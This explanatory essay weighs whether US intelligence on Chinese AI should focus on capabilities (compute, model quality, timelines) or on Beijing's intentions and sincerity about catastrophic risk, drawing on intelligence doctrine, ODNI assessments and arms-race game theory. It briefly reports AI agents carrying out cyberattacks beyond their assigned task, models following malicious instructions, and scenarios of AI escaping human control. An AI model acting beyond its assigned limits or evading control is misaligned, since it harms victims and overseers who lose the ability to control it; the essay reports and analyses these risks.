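# Capabilities or intentions: what US intelligence most needs to know about Chinese AI

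## What the United States might want to know about Chinese AI

Governments ask their intelligence services to judge what foreign rivals can do and what they intend to do. Analysts present these judgements formally in intelligence estimates, which are written to inform policy decisions when the facts are uncertain. Sherman Kent, the historian who ran the CIA's estimates office for most of the 1950s and 1960s, wrote in a 1968 essay that estimating is what one does when one does not know. For example, analysts can count the data-centre buildings on a site in China from a satellite photograph, but they have to estimate how many working chips are inside.

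An intelligence estimate may cover a rival's capabilities, its intentions or both. Capability means what a state or laboratory could do with the resources and systems it has or will soon have. Intention means what a state's leaders aim to do, including how they would act if circumstances changed. American officers have argued over how much weight each deserves since the years after the First World War, and the argument now applies to China's most advanced AI. Would US strategy change more if Washington knew how much computing power China has, how good its models are and how fast they are improving, or if it knew whether Beijing is sincere about catastrophic AI risk? Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass harm from AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

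Suppose two reports reach the White House in the same week. In one, analysts conclude that a Chinese laboratory is two months behind the best American one. In the other, a source close to Xi Jinping says he privately fears that people will lose control of advanced AI. These examples are invented, but real intelligence of either kind would be hard to get.

In response to the two-month report, officials could tighten export controls on chips, press American laboratories to guard their models against theft, or push for faster development at home. Whether they would depends on their earlier estimate of the gap. Officials who already put it at three months would probably carry on as before. Officials who had put it at two years might have planned to use that lead to test American models before release, and they would need a new plan.

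The Xi report is harder to act on. It could persuade Washington to offer talks on a joint limit. But a leader who fears losing control of AI may slow his laboratories down, or speed them up so that China has a system under its control before an American one arrives. Xi may also have meant for Americans to hear the remark.

The useful measure here is the value of information, meaning how much better a decision should turn out if the person making it learns a fact first. Even surprising news has no value in this sense if it would not change any decision.

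### The capabilities doctrine

The habit of putting capabilities first comes from the US Army. Under the Army's earlier doctrine, an intelligence officer estimated the enemy's mission and deduced from it what the enemy might do. Harold Kehm recounts in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates* that the Army changed its approach after the First World War. Critics felt that the old method allowed too much clairvoyance and came close to asking officers to guess the worst and stake everything on the guess. Shortly before the Second World War, an instructor at the Command and General Staff School settled the argument with the case of the German general von Kluck. In a single day of the previous war, von Kluck had changed his mind four times and issued three different orders, so an officer who read his intentions correctly in the morning could have been wrong a few hours later.

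Kehm wrote in *Studies in Intelligence* (1956), an in-house CIA journal whose contributors gave their own opinions, not the agency's. He describes the doctrine in the Army's field manual at the time. The intelligence officer tells the commander what the enemy can do, and the commander tests each of his own options against all of those capabilities before he decides. Kehm complains that people forget a further clause, under which the officer should also judge how likely the enemy is to use each capability, where there is evidence for it.

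In the same issue, the historian Abbot Smith extended the idea from the battlefield to national policy. He defined a capability as a course of action that a foreign nation could take and that would affect US security interests if it did. Smith thought that predicting what a nation will do was necessary but dangerous, and depended partly on luck. He thought analysts could learn a technique for setting out what a nation can do, with far less guesswork.

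Smith also separated gross capabilities, which ignore any opposition, from net capabilities, which take it into account. China's ability to send and support 150,000 troops in Indochina was a gross capability, while the Israeli army's ability to defeat any of its immediate neighbours was a net one. Policymakers mostly need to know net capabilities, but Smith noted that military authorities warned intelligence officers not to judge American plans and forces. As a result, no national estimate stated how Soviet troops would fare against the resistance they would meet in Europe. Kehm disliked Smith's two terms because he thought any capability exists only relative to stated circumstances, but he agreed that intelligence officers and planners had to work out such questions together.

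Capability and intention were already hard to separate in these texts. Smith observed that Britain could conquer Iceland and that this would harm American interests, yet no analyst would put it in an estimate because the conquest would serve no British objective. Leaving it out requires a judgement about British intentions. Colonel Sanford Kirtland had argued in a 1954 Air War College thesis that officers could not avoid such judgements, since the United States no longer had the overwhelming power to prepare for everything an enemy might do. The thesis's reviewer in the CIA journal warned that an analyst may believe he is using fairly solid data on capabilities when he is relying on guesses about intentions.

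Kehm's modest remedy was to include a paragraph on enemy intentions in every estimate, where analysts would either present the evidence for them or admit that no reliable evidence existed. He still thought analysts were right to stress measurable physical facts, because they could not measure intentions as precisely and an enemy could deceive them. These articles give little support for ignoring intentions altogether.

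### Compute, model quality and timelines

Chinese AI capability has three parts. One is compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models, which analysts usually measure in chips or arithmetic operations. Developers train a model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The model needs compute again each time somebody uses it, so a shortage can limit both how good a model a laboratory builds and how many copies of it can work at once.

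The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, says in its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) that advanced chips allow the largest AI models to train on massive datasets at speeds and scales that might otherwise be impossible. The 2025 edition reported that China had made progress with 7-nanometre-class chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining, using equipment it had acquired earlier. ODNI expected China to have difficulty making these chips in high quality and high volume without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. How many chips China already has, how fast factories can add to that stock and how much of it goes to AI are separate things to find out.

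Model quality means what the systems can do. Interest centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware, including American agencies, can run and test them. But a laboratory can also keep a model private. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China operates models that are not public, so the true gap between American and Chinese models may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

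That capability gap is how far Chinese models trail the best American ones, and analysts usually give it in months. They can note when an American model first reached a certain level on a test, then count the time until a Chinese model matched it. The gap depends on both countries' progress. If the leading American laboratory made no progress for two months, a Chinese laboratory two months behind would catch up without working any faster. An agency that reports a gap must therefore know about American laboratories as well as Chinese ones, which comes close to work that Smith's colleagues had orders to avoid.

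Timelines are forecasts of when Chinese laboratories will reach some level of ability. People most often mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and a forecast means little without one. Such a forecast still belongs under capability. Kehm insisted that an estimate must cover what the enemy will be able to do when the action takes place, which may be long after the analyst writes. He also wanted officers to keep revising their estimates. German capabilities against the Normandy landings were far smaller in June 1944 than anyone could have predicted nine months earlier. AI can also change a lot in nine months, and an accurate estimate of a Chinese model could be out of date before every required agency had approved it.

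### Ambition, belief and willingness to pay

The three main questions about intention are whether China aims to build AGI, whether its leaders believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether they would make real sacrifices to reduce that risk or keep an agreement after it had become inconvenient. Beijing is sincere if its leaders believe their own warnings and would give something up because of them.

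How much China's leaders want AGI is a separate question from how much they fear it, because they could want it badly and also be frightened of it. They could also have little interest in AGI and prefer to use AI in factories, hospitals and police cameras, in which case the United States would be the only one of the two countries racing to build AGI.

A leader's fear of AI also doesn't always match what he would sacrifice to reduce the danger. Xi might accept everything the most worried scientists tell him and still refuse to slow down, because he expects the Americans to carry on regardless. Or he might care little about catastrophe but sign a limit, and keep to it for as long as it suited him, because it would hold the United States back more than China. Smith warned that nations can pursue several conflicting objectives at once, "to the confusion of their own citizenry as well as of foreign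 intelligence officers". He wanted analysts to be very sure that an objective was deeply felt and would govern a nation's conduct before they ruled anything out because of it. A recording of Xi voicing his fears would be good evidence of what he believes, but much weaker evidence of what he would sacrifice.

This is why people who study bargaining between states look for a costly signal, an act that demands too great a sacrifice for an insincere party to imitate. A speech about AI safety doesn't qualify, because a government that believed none of it could give the same speech. Stopping a valuable training project in a way that outsiders could confirm would be harder to fake. Verification is a different tool. It means checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word, and the better it works, the less anyone needs to know about that party's sincerity.

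Kehm thought analysts could determine a nation's intentions more accurately than a single commander's, because they can observe the nation's past actions, economic circumstances and internal political pressures. This argument may not fit China well. In 2025 ODNI described Xi as intent on securing other leaders' personal loyalty to him. The more a country's policy depends on one man, the more judging its intentions resembles judging those of a single commander such as von Kluck.

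### What US intelligence agencies say in public

In the unclassified text of its annual worldwide threat assessment for Congress, ODNI judged in March 2025 that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It described a boom in Chinese generative AI and listed uses that Beijing was pursuing, including smart cities, mass surveillance, healthcare, scientific innovation and intelligent weapons. Speaking of China's power in general, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, called Beijing Washington's "most capable strategic competitor" that month, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat to U.S*.

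A year later ODNI used similar words about AI in particular. It called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and wrote, without the earlier "almost certainly", that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. It also wrote that China is driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad, through its talent pool, datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that AI had become a major subtheme of the whole document.

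The central public judgement about Chinese AI is thus about what Beijing intends to achieve and by when. ODNI does not forecast that China will meet that target date. Leadership in AI also need not mean AGI, since a country could lead in adoption and influence without trying to build it. The passages on Chinese AI in the two documents give no capability gap in months, no total for Chinese compute and no estimate of when a Chinese laboratory might reach AGI.

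The 2026 assessment does not cover Beijing's view of catastrophic AI risk, and neither does the China chapter of the 2025 assessment. The closest passage is a sentence in the 2025 chapter about Chinese initiatives to win international support for Beijing's "vision of AI governance", but it includes no judgement on whether worry about catastrophe motivates them. The same chapter lists corruption, demographic imbalances, and fiscal and economic struggles as what probably concerns China's leaders most.

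ODNI does judge what Chinese leaders think on other subjects, so the omission does not come from a rule against such judgments. In 2026 it assessed that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, and that Chinese officials probably fear the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, will make the United States more willing to start military action in a crisis. It also warned that better-protected US satellites will create a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another feel threatened and respond in kind.

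Both documents concentrate on the most direct threats of the coming year, and in both ODNI offers policymakers more information in a classified setting, so agencies may hold an unpublished view on Beijing's sincerity. The 2026 text calls it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", but it states this as a general principle and does not say whether anyone in Beijing agrees.

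## The case for putting capabilities first

Some strategists think American officials should plan around what Chinese laboratories can build and how soon, whatever Chinese leaders believe. They therefore see little need for a public judgement on whether Beijing fears losing control of AI. They rely on four arguments, three of which are older than modern AI.

### Four arguments

A country can do only as much harm as its capabilities allow. If no Chinese model can break into the software that runs American power stations, Beijing can't use one to cause a blackout, however hostile it is. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued similarly about the Chinese military in *The Gathering Storm* (2010), saying that China's restraint towards its neighbours was little guide to its future conduct because it did not yet have the forces to cause much trouble.

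Chinese AI can also cause harm without any decision by Beijing. In *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with advanced systems. Their models are open-weight, so a criminal in any country can download one. CNAS also cites a US government evaluation in which agents built on models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. CNAS wants officials to judge Chinese systems by what they can do and worry less about how far they trail American ones. A Chinese system that could run a hacking campaign by itself would be dangerous even if an American system were better. But CNAS still thinks it matters who builds the models, and it traces the most serious risks to the Chinese Communist Party and how it uses AI.

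Capabilities also tend to change more slowly than intentions. Von Kluck changed his mind four times in a day, but he could not have raised another army in that time. Xi could decide tomorrow that he wants a deal on AI, but a chip industry takes years to build. Scott Alexander writes in his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that China expects to need ten years to catch up with American chip production.

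Some AI capabilities change faster than that. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, strict enforcement of export controls would double the American advantage in compute in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. Model quality can jump with a single release. The argument that capabilities change slowly therefore holds well for factories, less well for chip stocks and poorly for models.

Mearsheimer's main argument is that analysts can see and count weapons, but intentions are in the minds of decision-makers, who sometimes lie to foreigners. Experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union wanted to dominate Eurasia. Even if analysts worked out what China's leaders want today, they could not know who will run the country's foreign policy in five or ten years.

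Only a handful of people know a country's plans for using force, so outsiders have to look for indirect clues. Sebastian Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), and in a summary for the Belfer Center, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, that all of these clues fail to reveal a great power's intentions. Deep cuts in weapons might be convincing, but great powers rarely make them because cuts would leave them vulnerable. Joining an international institution proves little when nobody can force a powerful member to obey the rules. Leaders also have reasons to mislead. An aggressor wants to look peaceful so that its victims relax, while a peaceful state may want to look aggressive to deter an attack.

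Rosato defines intentions as plans to threaten or use force, which doesn't cover Xi's view of AI risk. But Beijing seems to have much the same reasons to mislead others about that view. It could fake fear to slow American laboratories, or hide real fear to avoid seeming desperate for a deal.

Other scholars, including Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and colleagues (2016) in *Correspondence*, disputed Rosato's claim. Rosato also sets a demanding standard. He argues that great powers cannot be confident of each other's intentions, but intelligence agencies write estimates because they are not confident. If an agency raised its estimate of the chance that Beijing would keep an agreement from 20 percent to 60 percent, it would still be very unsure, but the change could matter a great deal to a president.

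The remaining argument, which is specific to AI, is that a developer who sincerely fears a catastrophe can still cause one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers every other state. They are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. They think that running one at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control, even with the best existing safeguards.

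A small example has already occurred at OpenAI, an American company. Its head, Sam Altman, names loss of human control as one of the two major risks of AI, according to Sweta Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. Yet The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes an episode involving the AI company Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident with a much stronger system, its managers' sincere concern about such risks would not help the victims.

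This shows that sincerity isn't enough. It presumably still helps, because a laboratory willing to make real sacrifices will test more and have fewer accidents. A laboratory's skill at controlling its models matters too, and analysts could miss it if they only counted chips and compared test scores.

### The lead as a safety budget

American laboratories can be careless too, and a lead over China gives them time to be careful. Suppose the best American model is L months ahead of the best Chinese one, and a precaution such as extra testing delays American work by d months. If Chinese work continues at its usual speed, the remaining lead is L − d months, so the United States can take the precaution and stay ahead only if d is less than L.

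If a precaution delayed American laboratories by six months, they would still be three months ahead if they had started with a nine-month lead, but two months behind if they had started with a four-month lead. Officials who approved the precaution believing the lead was nine months, when it was really four, would unintentionally give up first place.

Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, used this reasoning in a February 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He suggested that a country two years ahead could spend six months of that lead on safety. By November 2026, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months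 ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A six-month lead can easily absorb a six-week delay, but repeated delays are harder to absorb. Amodei also wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build the next one. Three 90-day waits add up to about nine months. They would set development back by less than that, since human researchers and older models could keep working, but they could still use up much of the lead.

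Chinese laboratories may slow down when American ones do, which the subtraction doesn't take into account. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that Chinese developers save effort by training on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation, and by copying methods that American laboratories have already proved. It estimates that they would be about twice as far behind without this help. If American laboratories held back new models, the Chinese would have less to copy. For example, if Chinese developers worked at half speed during a six-month American delay, they would gain three months instead of six, and a four-month American lead would shrink to one month rather than disappear.

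Alexander thinks the safety rules under discussion cost far too little to decide the race. The bills he considers would make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks. He puts the cost of such tests at about $25 million, compared with perhaps $25 billion to $75 billion to train a future flagship model. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He allows another 1 percent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

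When Alexander wrote, he put the American advantage in compute at tenfold. A 2 percent cost from the rules would reduce it to about 9.8 times. He treats a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years, so by the same conversion the rules would shorten the American lead by less than a week.

In his account, export controls matter far more than testing rules, so anyone worried about losing the race should worry about chips first. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Direct sales of advanced chips to China could cut that to about twice as much.

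Alexander and Amodei are mostly talking about different precautions. Almost any lead is large enough to allow for a disclosure rule, so officials don't need a precise estimate of the gap before they adopt one. They do need a precise estimate before they adopt a delay of several months. According to Rhodium Group, this reasoning leads Anthropic and many advocates of tough technology controls to a harder policy. They argue that the United States has to slow China's laboratories if it wants to slow its own.

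### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country's lead in AI is no reassurance if the country behind it is about to build something its rivals can't tolerate. Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (a founder of the data company Scale AI) propose that states deter such projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate others through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would expect them to sabotage the project before it was finished.

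The first step is espionage. Once a state knows what to aim at, its agents could quietly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues think leaders might go as far as bombing data centres, though they think this would probably be unnecessary.

The threat to disrupt a dangerous Chinese AI project works only if American agencies know where the project is, what it is for and how close it is to finishing. Suppose they need two months to disrupt it. If they learn of it six months before it is due to finish, Beijing has good reason to expect it to fail, but a week's notice would leave them too little time to act. They also have to know which data centres the project uses, because many only run everyday services, and attacking those would start a conflict without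 stopping the project.

States that threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project do not need to trust the people running it. In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, a rival's superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. A Chinese leader would therefore face the same threat of sabotage whether sincere or not. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think states need lengthy treaty negotiations either, as long as each understands that the others can and will act. China could make the same threat against American projects.

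But deterrence does require some judgement of how people will behave. Hendrycks and colleagues say that dangerous AI must stay in the hands of rational actors, and Chinese leaders would have to believe that Washington would carry out its threat but not go on to start a war. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) cautions that AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight. If so, there may be no warning and no clear moment to act, and a nervous government might sabotage a project that was years from success.

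### Who argues for it now

*Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for frontier systems. It also recommends that officials rehearse possible American moves to block a Chinese AGI project, and prepare to steal the technology if China develops AGI first. CNAS thinks AGI could change the balance of power in five ways, one of which is loss of control.

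CNAS wants better monitoring of capabilities, but it also considers intentions. Its report looks closely at whether China is pursuing AGI and finds a "messy and still-developing mix" of approaches. The report also recommends diplomatic channels.

Anthropic takes a firmer position on chips. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, it calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier AI and argues that democracies should keep their lead mainly by not helping Beijing catch up.

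Chris McGuire has the most developed version of this policy. He led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, he predicted that China would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. His evidence includes the two governments' AI talks in 2024. He writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

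McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen its export controls and hope Beijing responds well, wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis, or apply "maximum pressure", which he prefers. He put the American lead at eight months and thought that closing loopholes in the controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. The United States could then spend six months on precautions and still be at least a year ahead. McGuire would still hold talks with Beijing, but only on safety, and he would not bargain over the controls.

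McGuire added a historical argument in September, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. By then he put the lead at six months to a year. He argues that countries have signed agreements on strategic weapons either when they were roughly equal or after one accepted that it couldn't win. His best example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that his country could not afford to keep racing. McGuire thinks China will limit its AI only when it reaches a similar conclusion.

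This policy targets China's capabilities, but it rests on a judgement about Beijing's intentions. McGuire is sure that Beijing is acting in bad faith now, and he expects it to bargain once it is far enough behind. Beijing might instead spend even more on its own chips, a worry that Alexander mentions but finds too clever to justify selling China better hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow China in any case, because AI progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware.

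A writer for the National Institute for Public Policy trusts Beijing even less than McGuire does, and claims that it favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. He already believes Beijing is insincere, which helps explain why he would rather have intelligence about chips.

### British weapons and worst-case estimates

Britain has nuclear weapons that could destroy American cities, but they do not alarm Washington because American officials are confident that no British government wants to attack the United States. Capabilities alone therefore do not identify threats. Mearsheimer's critics make this point more generally. In the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Addressing the China Challenge*, a reviewer accuses him of missing the role of politics and purpose in what great powers do.

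Rosato would apply his theory even to Britain. In his later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, he argues that the British and Americans were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions between 1895 and 1906, when they were supposedly becoming friends. He may be right about that period, but it is harder to see how his theory explains why Americans aren't concerned about British missiles today.

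Planning on capabilities also encourages worst-case estimates. If an analyst lists everything China could do with its AI but doesn't say what it probably will do, cautious officials will prepare for the most frightening possibility. Mearsheimer himself wrote that anyone who judged China's intentions from its growing navy would probably decide that it was bent on aggression, and that Chinese observers of American forces would reach the same conclusion about the United States. Each country would then arm against the other, which is the security dilemma. The Atlantic Council finds remarkably little evidence that America's rivals are set on overturning the existing order, and thinks that assuming they are can distract officials from the danger of war through misperception.

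Those who put capabilities first usually reply that Washington already treats China as a rival. ODNI does so in its public assessments, and successive administrations have restricted chip sales on that basis. An analyst can estimate how many chips China has without first establishing again that China, unlike Britain, is a rival.

This answers the British example well, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of worst-case estimates, because rivals differ in what they will risk and what they will agree to. The Soviet Union was plainly a rival in 1963, when it signed a treaty with the United States limiting nuclear tests, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. An American official who knew only the size of the Soviet arsenal would have had little reason to expect the treaty.

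## The case for putting intentions first

Other strategists worry more that Washington will misread what Beijing wants, which could happen even with a perfect count of China's chips. If American officials wrongly conclude that China is racing to build AGI, they may start a race that nobody in Beijing had planned. If Chinese leaders are afraid of AI and American officials don't notice, Washington may never propose a limit that both governments would accept.

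### How two cautious countries start an arms race

The argument begins with the security dilemma: many of the steps a government takes to protect its country also threaten other countries. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), contrasted this with a person who puts bars on the windows, which alarms only criminals. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. The British often overlooked this when they complained about the German fleet.

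Jervis explains how two countries can end up in an arms race even if both only want to be safe. The leaders of one country build weapons because they fear an attack. They know they have no plans to start a war, and they assume the other country's leaders know it too. But the other leaders can't be sure, so they build weapons of their own. The first country's leaders reason that a peaceful country would have had nothing to fear from them, so the other country must be planning an attack, and they build more.

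Jervis found this reasoning in a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be a target of the treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars have to fear. By this logic, a complaint from Moscow about the treaty was evidence that it was planning an attack.

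Officials who think this way can also miss the option of mutual restraint. In a 1903 memo, the British army considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis noticed that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

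The opposite mistake can be even worse. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War. Jervis thought their policy was well designed for a Germany content with the existing order, but that it "helped destroy Europe" when applied to Hitler's Germany.

### Greedy states and frightened states

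A government needs to know what kind of rival it faces. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) distinguishes greedy states, which want to expand or gain power for reasons other than safety, from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by building stronger forces and showing resolve. An insecure state is harder to handle, because the same forces could frighten it into building more of its own.

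In his book *Rational Theory of International Politics*, Glaser argues that a state's strategy should depend on its own motives, on material conditions such as military power, and on what it knows about its rival's motives. He said in GW Research (2011), a university magazine, that disagreement over the rival's motives lay behind some of the deepest American arguments about foreign policy. Cold War hawks thought the Soviet Union wanted to overturn the existing order, while doves thought it was mostly reacting to American threats. The two sides could agree on the number of Soviet missiles and still recommend opposite policies.

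Glaser also argues that it is less risky to cooperate with a state that probably wants only security, because such a state is more likely to reciprocate. Reciprocating also shows the government that cooperated first that its rival isn't greedy. The argument doesn't require certainty about the rival's motives.

A state can be both greedy and insecure, however, and Glaser says in Foreign Affairs that China and Russia probably are. American restraint might tempt such a rival, but a build-up might frighten it. Beijing could want to overtake the United States in AI, as ODNI believes, and also fear what Americans would do with AGI. An estimate that merely called China greedy or insecure would be of little use to a president, who would need to know how Chinese leaders would probably react if the United States held back and if it sped up.

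### Starting the race by trying to win it

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Critics of the proposal doubt that China is also racing to build it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify this.

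Suppose the critics are right, and Beijing mostly wants AI for its factories and hospitals. Washington then announces an emergency programme to build AGI, and senior officials say that whoever builds it first will dominate the world. Chinese leaders who had doubted that AGI was close would wonder whether the Americans knew something they didn't. Even those who still had doubts might not want to risk being wrong. They would move chips and engineers to a Chinese AGI project, and American analysts would find it. The officials who had called for the American programme would then cite the Chinese project as proof that they had been right about China, even though their own programme had prompted it.

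The United States might look especially threatening because it is already ahead. Glaser describes how Chinese leaders saw President Obama's decision to move more American forces to East Asia as a sign of hostility, because they thought the United States already had enough forces there for its stated purposes. They might react the same way if the United States, which already has the best AI models, announced a crash programme to build better ones.

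Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that a policy of racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They use a simple game to show why a country's best choice may depend on what its rival does. In the game, the United States and China each decide whether to race. The table gives the results for the United States, with higher numbers being better, first as supporters of racing see the game and then as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it should look.

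| Whose view | US choice | Result if China holds back | Result if China races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Supporters of racing | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Race | 3 | 1 |

Supporters of racing think the United States does better by racing, whether or not China races. Racing gives the United States a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a reason to defect even though both would be better off if neither did. Intelligence about China's plans would have no value for this decision, because the United States would race either way.

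Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three of the numbers. They lower the result from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because they think a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including war and loss of control. They lower the result from 4 to 3 for racing alone, because the leader might not be able to dominate anyone. A rival could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. They raise the result from 3 to 5 when both hold back, mainly because the two countries could then work together on safety.

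If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 5 instead of 3. If China races, the United States still does slightly better by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit has good reason to do the same. Knowing what China intends is valuable in this game because the best US choice depends on it.

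The new result depends heavily on the third change. With only the other two, racing and holding back would be equally good if China held back, and racing would still be better if China raced. An official who expects little from cooperation with Beijing could therefore accept everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the dangers of a race and still favor racing.

The numbers also imply how sure Washington would need to be that China will hold back. Let p be the probability that it does. Holding back is worth 5p to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better if p is more than one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters much, so one third is just an illustration. If being the only one to hold back were worth −4 instead of 0, the order would stay the same, but p would have to be more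 than about 71 percent. People who dread a Chinese victory would therefore need much better evidence of Chinese restraint to favor holding back.

This calculation assumes that China's choice doesn't depend on what the United States does. If an American sprint made China certain to race, sprinting would be worth only 1. With the original numbers, the United States would do better to hold back as long as there was more than a one in five chance that China would do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this effect is real, since a country that races may convince its rival that it has to race too. They take no position on what to do about a rival that will race no matter what.

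In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser argues that a country should build up its forces if its security requires it, even if this might provoke a war. But he thinks the United States made a mistake when it put several warheads on each missile during the Cold War. The Soviet Union did the same, which made American land-based missiles more vulnerable. He thinks both countries would have been safer if neither had done it.

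### A limit that both governments want

In older arms races, countries worried about falling behind or ending up in a war. Rendall and colleagues say AI adds a new danger, that people could lose control of what they build. A Chinese leader who believed this might see little benefit in reaching superintelligence first, because he could be among its first victims.

Sincerity affects which version of the game China's leaders think they are playing. Leaders who think they could control superintelligence and use it to dominate others would want to race whatever Washington did. Leaders who expect it to escape their control would see more value in mutual restraint, and might hold back if they trusted the Americans to do the same. Both groups could have the same chips, models and capability gap with the United States, but they would respond differently to an American offer of a joint limit. A president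 with no information about their beliefs might never make that offer.

But frightened Chinese leaders might still race, even if they would most like both countries to hold back, because they don't trust the United States to do so. American analysts would therefore need to find out what Chinese leaders believe about the United States as well as about AI.

### What the next analyst should study

Even someone who thinks capabilities matter more could also accept a more practical argument for putting intentions first. An agency assigning ten more analysts should ask where they would add the most to what it already knows. Chinese developers publish many of their models, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke credit recent ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI with setting the global standard for open-source performance. Ten more analysts might test these models better, but many people already do this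 work.

ODNI's public assessments don't cover whether Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI. Ten analysts could spend a year on that question, reading party documents, tracing which scientists have access to senior officials, and comparing what those officials say in public with what they say in private. They might learn more than they would by studying China's AI capabilities, because they would start out knowing much less.

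This argument is weakest for the unpublished Chinese models that Carlos Perez describes, because outsiders can't test them. A laboratory has more reason to keep a model private if it is useful for cyberattacks or weapons research, so the published models could be the ones that matter least to Washington.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the publication of so many leading models as a sign that no race to AGI is under way. If they are right, China would probably publish much less once it started to race, and American agencies would lose their easiest source of information on Chinese capabilities just when they needed it most. They would at least notice the drop in releases, which would be evidence about China's intentions.

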